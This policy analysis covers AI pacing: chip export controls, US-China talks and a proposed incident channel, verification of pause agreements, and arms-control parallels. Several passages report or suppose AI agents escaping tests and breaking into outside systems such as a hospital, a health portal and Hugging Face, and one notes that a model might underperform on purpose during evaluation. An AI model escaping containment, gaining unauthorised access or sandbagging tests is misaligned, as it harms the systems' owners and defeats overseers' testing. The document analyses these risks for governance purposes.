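Some ways around the new rule may remain. Mint reports that middlemen might lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that large numbers of H200 chips are said to be in Hong Kong. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The department will decide case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

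### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to passing three more measures as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include them, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though the White House could still ask for changes to this one.

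The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder by requiring ways to track chips' locations. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to do the same. The Match Act might matter most in the long run, because Chinese chip production is limited in large part by how hard it is to obtain advanced tools.

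A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would write limits on cloud access into law, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

### Could controls make China harder to deal with?

Opponents say that export controls speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. According to the bank UBS, Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028.

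The satellite comparison is weakened by the fact that China already wanted its own chip industry and has discouraged its companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed it. Selling China more chips would therefore help its developers now without guaranteeing lasting dependence on American chips. But if controls do speed up Chinese production, their benefit will shrink after a few years, which would make them more useful for a slowdown in 2027 than for one in 2030.

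Controls may also make Beijing less willing to hold back. In July, China denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese leaders who hear Americans call for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls could reasonably conclude that the aim is to keep China behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the laggard slightly less willing to join a pause but makes it safer for the leader to pause alone. Which effect matters more depends on how long the slowdown needs to be. A lead of several months is long enough for a 60-day wait without Chinese help, but not for the many years that Lifland wants.

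Qian doubts that a longer lead would produce restraint. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China rests on much more than the measured gap between models, so no gap will feel large enough. The three chip bills give no reason to think otherwise, since they would not require American developers to spend any of the extra time on safety.

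## Talks and possible agreements between the United States and China

If China keeps developing AI at its current pace, the United States can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. If Beijing slowed its own developers too, both countries could hold back for longer. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024, but in public they have talked about risks and emergencies and not about the pace of development.

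### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Radio China report in 24 Chasa. The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

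Neither government gave a full public explanation for this. One likely reason is that they wanted different things. Beijing most wanted to change the US technology restrictions, which Washington had said beforehand were not negotiable. The delegations were also mismatched, since the White House sent technology specialists while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team.

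In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so it made no new concession. The agreement had no means of enforcement, but it put China's position on record.

Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). That concern suggests Mythos's hacking ability helped revive the talks, though the timing doesn't prove it. Neither government wants criminals to have such a tool, so this is easier to discuss than the race between them.

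Former American officials also argued that talks would benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's progress and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

### The September agreement

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks on AI in New York in September, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). Including AI in the trade negotiations brings it to the attention of senior officials and lets each side exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other subjects. However, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI.

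During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for incidents. Each government published its own account:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
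| Emergencies | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "SI" | Uses "AI" throughout |

The American wording comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

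The commitments are almost identical. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the word can cover incidents caused by current systems, even though none of them is superintelligent in the usual sense. A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident or describes what one side must tell the other.

The governments also disagree about international governance of AI. Two days after the Chinese announcement, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

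### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent planned to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen the following week to discuss these subjects and the emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

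Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement includes it. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent's account also does not specify whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation as a whole, a question the Centrum.cz article raises.

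Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or date. The announcement was a change of tone for Trump, who had rejected Amodei's call for pacing in September.

It is unclear whether the formal exchange due in November took place. VOA had expected it around the Shenzhen summit, so the planned meeting between Bessent and He may have been the exchange itself or a preparation for it. But on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the exchange was still due that month. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. News coverage in the following days does not appear to mention a meeting, a list of participants or a result.

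On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of going against the consensus between Trump and Xi. Its complaints, as reported by United Daily News, included the new limits on renting computing power abroad and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets. The two leaders were still due to meet again later that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

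If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack from an American network and might suspect the American government. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

With a working channel, the company would notice the escape and report it to its own government. Officials would judge whether it was serious enough to pass on. If it was, technical staff would tell their Chinese counterparts what the agent was doing and how to stop it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

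American reporting rules are too slow for this purpose. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would come long after the hospital needed help, and there is no general federal duty to report. China's cybersecurity rules give companies a few hours to report serious incidents, but they were not written for AI agents that escape during tests. Companies can also be slow to recognise an incident. According to OpenAI's August report on the break-in at Hugging Face, the company realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended on 13 July.

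The two countries would also need to agree on which incidents require notification. Triolo suggests notification when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for notification whenever a model escapes or goes out of control.

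Some real incidents would meet one of these thresholds but not another. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, it met the kind of threshold Triolo describes, but it would have met Chan's only if it did serious damage. MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure, which might require a notice only under the Chinese account's proposal. A low threshold produces more warnings, but it also means that companies and governments disclose more embarrassing failures to a rival.

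To contain the hospital attack, Chinese technicians would need to know which systems the agent could reach and which flaws it was exploiting. They would not need the model's weights or to know how the company trained it. But government hackers can also use a flaw that nobody has fixed, so each side might withhold the details the other most needs. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

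A government could also use the channel to falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. The recipient would have more reason to believe the claim if the sender helped to shut the attack down. Even an honest message would be useless if the other government didn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

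An incident channel doesn't slow research or require either country to give up an activity that a rival could take over. Its main benefit is to make conflict after an accident less likely and help contain the damage. It might also prevent later accidents. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without incident notices, the two countries cannot build up a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. Preventing accidents this way depends on both governments passing the lessons to their developers.

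### From a bioweapons ban to a full pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei considers agreements with China ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The table below adds intermediate steps taken from the talks so far and from his proposals for American law.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What it still gains if the other cheats | What it needs at home |
|---|---|---|---|
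| Ban on AI-assisted bioweapons | Models that help to make them, perhaps including some open-weight releases | Its own models are harder to misuse | Safeguards on models, but no slowdown |
| Incident notices | Some secrecy | It can still explain its own accidents | Reporting duties, but no slowdown |
| Human control of major military actions | Some speed in battle | Fewer accidents by its own forces | Military rules, but no slowdown |
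| Common tests before release | Some weeks of sales | Safer products | A power to require tests |
| Matching waits before using new models for research | Some research speed | More time to study its own models | A limit on internal use |
| Full pause | Further progress at the frontier | The American pause still delays the frontier by up to the lead, a Chinese one hardly at all | A power to stop training and research |

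A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons would mostly repeat what the two governments have already promised. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits biological weapons however a country develops them. The new obligation would be to stop companies' models from helping terrorists. Either country would gain little by cheating, since an epidemic could reach its own population.

This ban might still be harder on China than on the United States, because Chinese companies release the weights of more of their best models, and users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. Developers might have to leave dangerous biology out of the training data or keep some models closed. If China agreed to the ban but didn't enforce it, careful American companies would still make their own models safer, but terrorists could use the Chinese ones.

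A military agreement would be more tempting to break. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent. If one side kept a person in every decision and the other secretly didn't, the first could be slower in battle. A promise limited to nuclear launches is easier to keep because few commanders would want a machine to make that decision.

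Common tests before release are the most ambitious subject that officials have publicly put on the agenda, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging methods. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The United States could build on its voluntary review of up to 30 days, and China on the security assessment it requires of many public services. The Chinese tests concentrate on political content, discrimination and privacy, so adding the same hacking or biology test in both countries would be a real change. A shared test still wouldn't limit what either country's companies did with a model internally.

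Only the last two agreements in the table would slow development itself, and cheating on them would matter much more. Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If China secretly ignored a matching wait, it would gain about two months on the United States, which has a lead of perhaps seven months and would probably still be ahead. If China secretly continued at its old speed during a full pause, it would catch up after seven months and then take the lead. The United States could therefore risk a short wait without being sure that China was complying, but a pause of a year or more would depend on verification.

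If the United States cheated, China's restraint would achieve even less, because frontier AI capabilities would arrive at about the same time as without an agreement. China may therefore want stronger guarantees than the United States does for the same agreement.

The two countries would also prefer different kinds of slowdown. The United States would probably ask for both to stop for the same length of time, and China for both to stop at the same capability level. If both stopped for six months, the United States would keep its lead, because China would have promised not to catch up during that time. A capability threshold would stop American companies first, which would let Chinese companies catch up. A compromise could let China close part of the gap, but the United States would have to agree to this.

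Neither country has to slow down before it signs such an agreement. Congress could pass a waiting period that would take effect only when China adopted an equivalent one. But each government needs a legal way to keep its promise. The voluntary White House accord doesn't provide one, and Beijing would need a new rule or direct orders to cover what its companies do internally.

### How much further could the talks go?

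American officials mostly treat their lead as what makes talks possible. Bessent said in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because America was ahead. In November he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On this view, guardrails are acceptable if they don't reduce the lead. That would allow everything in the table down to common tests and perhaps exclude the rest.

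The history of the talks only partly supports Bessent's view. America was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks made no progress. A lead may make American leaders feel safe enough to talk, as Chan suggests about Trump, but it doesn't give China a reason to agree to anything.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan also considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Their case is strong for the near term, because after three summits in 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, a channel without published rules, and a military principle that only one of them had described in any detail.

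Other analysts expect little more for now but think small steps could lead to larger ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation to build on.

Chinese official statements support talks much more clearly than they support a slowdown. Guo called the dialogue with the United States an important way to spread the benefits of AI. Yuyuan Tantian was more specific and more optimistic, reporting that people involved in the Chinese negotiations wanted to move on to practical questions in November. It proposed common definitions of a "major risk" and of serious loss of control, as well as consequences for failing to report an incident. But it didn't propose limits on training, and Global Times had attacked Amodei's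 pacing essay as a way to hold China back.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A similar concern underlies Amodei's waiting period. However, the scientists who attend such meetings are self-selected, and their signatures don't bind the Chinese government.

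The argument for expecting more from talks is that both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI, since an uncontrolled system would threaten them both whichever country built it. Xi and Trump have each said something similar. Lifland's hope for a much longer slowdown depends on Beijing coming to take this danger seriously.

So far the two leaders have accepted the danger in principle, but their statements don't show how much either would give up to avoid it. Jake Sullivan had the impression that Chinese leaders still found loss of control rather abstract. A serious accident could change that, but it could also lead each country to blame the other, especially if the incident channel still had no agreed rules. Exchanging evidence about near-misses early would be a less dangerous way to find out whether they have fears in common.

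### Restraint as a signal or a bargaining chip

If the United States slowed down first, Beijing might conclude that Washington was serious about the danger. It might also use the time to catch up. Cold War arms control offers examples of both.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But Kennedy gave up relatively little, because underground tests could continue and the United States had just finished a large series in the atmosphere. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to follow. It refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

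Biological weapons are a more troubling case. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and his decision helped to produce the international ban of 1972. The Soviet government signed the ban but secretly expanded its programme. The United States lost little military strength by renouncing biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up a decisive lead in AI might have no such protection.

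These cases suggest that a first move works best when the side making it would lose little if the other refused to follow, and when the other side already wants something similar. A few months of American restraint could carry little risk, because it would use up only part of the American lead. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether China already wants similar restraint.

Beijing probably learned very little about Washington's intentions from Anthropic's delay, since Trump didn't order it and the company's competitors continued. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China and supports tighter chip controls, so Chinese officials have little reason to see its delay as a friendly gesture. A federal law that slowed every American developer would be a much clearer signal. It would also address part of Global Times' complaint, because American companies would bear most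 of the burden.

The objection is that Washington should demand something from China in return for any slowdown. If American companies hold back anyway, Beijing can benefit without promising anything. Bessent applied pressure in November. He had pushed for the new limits on overseas computing power for months, and the Commerce Department issued them hours before he left for Asia, which strengthened his position, according to the Los Angeles Times. The summit still went ahead, but nothing published since shows that the pressure won a concession on AI.

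Pressure on China also depends on a believable offer, because a threat to keep racing gives China a reason to slow down only if it expects the United States to do the same. Trump has repeatedly said that he won't hold American developers back, which makes the threat credible but also makes it hard to believe that the United States would slow down. A limited first move could make the offer more believable. For example, the United States could order a 60-day pause in large training runs and extend it only if China began a comparable one. If China refused, the United States would lose at most two months of its lead and would learn something about Chinese intentions that years of talks might not reveal.

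## Verification and agreements among many states

The longer a pause lasts, the more each side needs evidence that the other has stopped. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites and that the rules must cover secret military work. A less demanding agreement might be possible sooner. But in *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack was still calling for serious efforts to begin, so the five years may hardly have started.

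| What to check | Main means | How well they work now |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist and who owns them | Production and sales records | Researchers can trace about 78 percent of frontier chips to an owner |
| Where the chips are | Satellites, power data, inspections | Well for large sites, badly for small or hidden ones |
| The size of a training run | Records of computing work, partial reruns | Some parts work in demonstrations, but not yet between rival states |
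| The use of AI to build AI | Embedded evaluators, computer logs, whistleblowers | Only where a company admits evaluators or an employee speaks up |
| Releases | Using or downloading the model | Well for public releases, badly for private ones |

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides chip control into three tasks for inspectors: finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and monitoring how declared sites use theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

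Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of them, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 each, although most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary small owners.

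Satellites find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A 1,000-chip site can use cooling units like those on many other buildings, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. If a government hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. However, the 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

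How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. Detailed proposals would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, a secret site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days but need almost eight years to pass the highest. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it would have to fall over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, as one estimate suggests, the limit must fall tenfold in a little over two years to keep banning models of the same ability.

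Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready for use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could do some of the work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also suggests a new method, asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which they couldn't do if they had secretly sold them. The United States could try both methods while enforcing its export controls, and an international agreement could adopt whatever worked.

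### Checking training runs and releases

An inspector who has found the chips still needs to know what they are being used for, but neither companies nor armed forces want to show a rival their software and data. Harack and colleagues propose that devices on the data centre's network calculate a short code from the data passing through and give it to the other country. The code doesn't reveal the data, but the developer can't change the data later without producing a different code.

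The two countries would also build a neutral data centre that both guard. The developer would bring its training records there, and a program would confirm that they match the codes. The program could then repeat selected parts of the training to check whether they produce the declared model. The other country would learn only whether the run had followed the rules. Repeating the whole run would be the most reliable test, but it would take as much computing as the original.

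Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install the network devices within months, because making them doesn't require the most advanced chip factories. But the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown, and nobody has publicly solved the security problems of the neutral data centre. The alternative is to build new checks into the AI chips. Such chips would take several years to replace enough of the old ones, and each country might suspect the other of adding hidden functions. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

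Some current chips offer a weaker form of protection called confidential computing, which lets a program run on private data and reveal only the result. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on data they kept secret from each other. He thinks companies and regulators could use this method widely today for commercial models. But it wasn't designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, so he wouldn't rely on it for state secrets.

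All these methods apply only to computers that a country has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a computing cluster's traffic, explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work. An agreement therefore needs good records and a good search for hidden sites. Without them, a government could declare half its chips, follow every rule for those chips and train its next model on the rest.

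Releases take much less to verify, because anyone can see what is on sale or download open weights. It is harder to tell whether the developer tested the model properly first. A developer might submit one version for testing and release another, which an inspector could detect by comparing hashes of the two. A model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, which comparing hashes would not reveal. If a company supplied a model only to its country's intelligence service, outsiders would probably never know.

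### Watching AI build AI

A ban on using AI to improve AI would be the hardest to check, because useful research can require very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is 10,000 times higher. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

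But small experiments are not enough to reach the frontier. Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in big training runs. A country that controlled large clusters could therefore slow research considerably without finding every small cluster.

Researchers are also easier to monitor than chips, at least for now. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including interviews, automatic review of code, and statements signed by employees from different departments, though he says some aren't ready or may turn out to be undesirable. He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.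 Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt.

If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors will learn much less from counting researchers. A company can copy a model in moments, and a small model can run on consumer hardware. But a government can monitor an AI system's every action without facing the legal and moral objections to monitoring a person that way.

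Embedded evaluators are the best existing way to learn how a company uses its models internally. They have a precedent in nuclear power, where the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and still limit what those evaluators see, so Beijing would have little reason to trust the evaluators. An international agreement would need evaluators who answer to the other side, or to a body that both sides control.

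Whistleblowers can reveal a project that no inspector knows about. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI informants, with asylum for them and their families. Whistleblowing would probably expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, because Chinese employees face greater danger if they speak out.

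Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to check than a ban on all AI research. It covers one new model at a time, and that model needs a large cluster to run. An auditor could identify the model's weights by their hash and use computer logs to see when the company ran it. The exemption for safety work would be harder to check, because an evaluator would have to read what the model was working on and decide whether it counted as safety work, and a rival government might disagree with that decision.

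### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

An agreement could become harder to keep even with good verification at the start. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly resume development.

Suppose the follower cheats. It advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If its own research speed stays constant, then

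*months to catch up = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)*

Copying helps less as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up, and Gan chooses the inputs so that, at the start of the pause, the follower is 12 months from catching up.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. As in Gan's model of competing companies, computing power doubles every six months, so the pace of research it can support doubles every year. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster, even though the capability gap hasn't changed, and the leader has less time to notice and respond.

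Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, or 1 if the other side catches it in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, and the other side has *w* months to respond, that requires

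*m ≥ 0.383/w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains by not racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

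The agreement can last until month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would bring the end forward to month 10.9.

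Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast. The model also treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If being first to build such AI were all that mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat. The model's standard for success is also low, because monitoring only has to be good enough to deter cheating, and at that level an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of catching an attempt would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring at the start as either country in the example would pay for.

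The general point is more convincing than the date because it assumes only that chips keep accumulating while capabilities stand still. It suggests that a long pause should limit new chips as well as training. Only two of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. Committing both countries to equal, verified safety research also helps by making the agreement more valuable, and adds more than six months in Gan's example.

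Agreements are even harder when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. A follower six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement in the example to begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

### What the test ban and SALT suggest

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors because it banned nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. Small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check for them, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

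A public release is AI's closest equivalent to an atmospheric nuclear test. Governments could ban the release of models above some level of ability and check for themselves whether others complied. Such a ban would keep dangerous tools from criminals, but companies could keep training and using models internally, just as the superpowers kept testing underground. The test ban treaty at least ended most radioactive fallout, which the public feared, whereas a release ban would not reduce the danger that Amodei's waiting period addresses.

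SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. It also prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them. Large data centres, like silos, take a long time to build and are visible from above, so a treaty could limit the number of sites above 10 megawatts, or their total power, with few inspections.

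But SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count, and both sides added warheads. Developers could respond similarly to a limit on data centres by installing better chips and improving their algorithms. At the pace of algorithmic progress assumed above, after two years the same chips would do work that originally took eight times as many.

A limit on recursive self-improvement resembles neither agreement, because the restricted work leaves no debris, needs no new building, and looks much like permitted work on the same computers. Nuclear inspectors can often find traces of banned work long after it has stopped, for instance by wiping surfaces for uranium particles, but a company can completely erase a computer's memory. A closer but discouraging comparison is the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly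 broke.

Later arms control is more encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into each other's missile bases. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles possible. But AI inspectors would need access to some of a country's most valuable secrets, whereas missile inspectors mostly counted and measured objects. Even a strong legal right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

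### Who has to take part

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty was still worthwhile, because Chinese fallout did not cancel the reduction in American and Soviet fallout. An AI agreement is more vulnerable to outsiders, since one that reaches the frontier can end the delay in AI development for everyone.

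The United States and China would have to take part because nearly all frontier developers are there. The next most important participants are the places that make chips or chipmaking machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce the fast memory that the processors need. If these companies reported every chip and machine they sold, inspectors could track nearly all new chips made outside China.

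Without Beijing's cooperation, a chip registry would not cover Chinese factories, which make AI chips without ASML's best machines and could soon supply most of China's demand. The registry would therefore miss a growing share of the chips that matter most to Washington.

Countries that host large data centres matter too, because a company could rent computing power there to escape limits at home. They include the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which have no company at the frontier but could host someone else's training run. Open-weight developers belong in the agreement even if they are some months behind, because inspectors can never control a model once its weights are released. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, but France and the Emirates also have some.

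Countries other than the leaders have a reason to stay out of an agreement, since they benefit from the leaders' caution whether or not they join, and they could attract business by having no rules. Environmental agreements face the same problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. It also paid poorer members to make the change, and eventually every country joined.

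Chips could serve the same purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a rule under which suppliers would normally refuse to send AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the agreement. That would make it very hard for nearly every country except China to build a frontier model. The rule would not affect chips a country already has, and it would give smugglers more to gain.

A short agreement could work without countries that have little computing power. If each halving of computing power puts a country just over three months further behind, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, one with a sixty-fourth of the leaders' computing power would be about a year and a half behind, or less if it copied their models. States could leave such a country out of a six-month pause but not a five-year one.

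Many governments would also see refusing chips to outsiders as a way for two powers to keep the best AI to themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by promising members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. Most countries accepted, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. An AI agreement could offer members chips, or the use of advanced models in shared data centres. Harack and colleagues consider joint projects of this kind already verifiable, because the members of a shared institution normally see how it uses their resources. Members would also have a reason to stay, because a country that left would lose its access.

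### What middle powers can contribute

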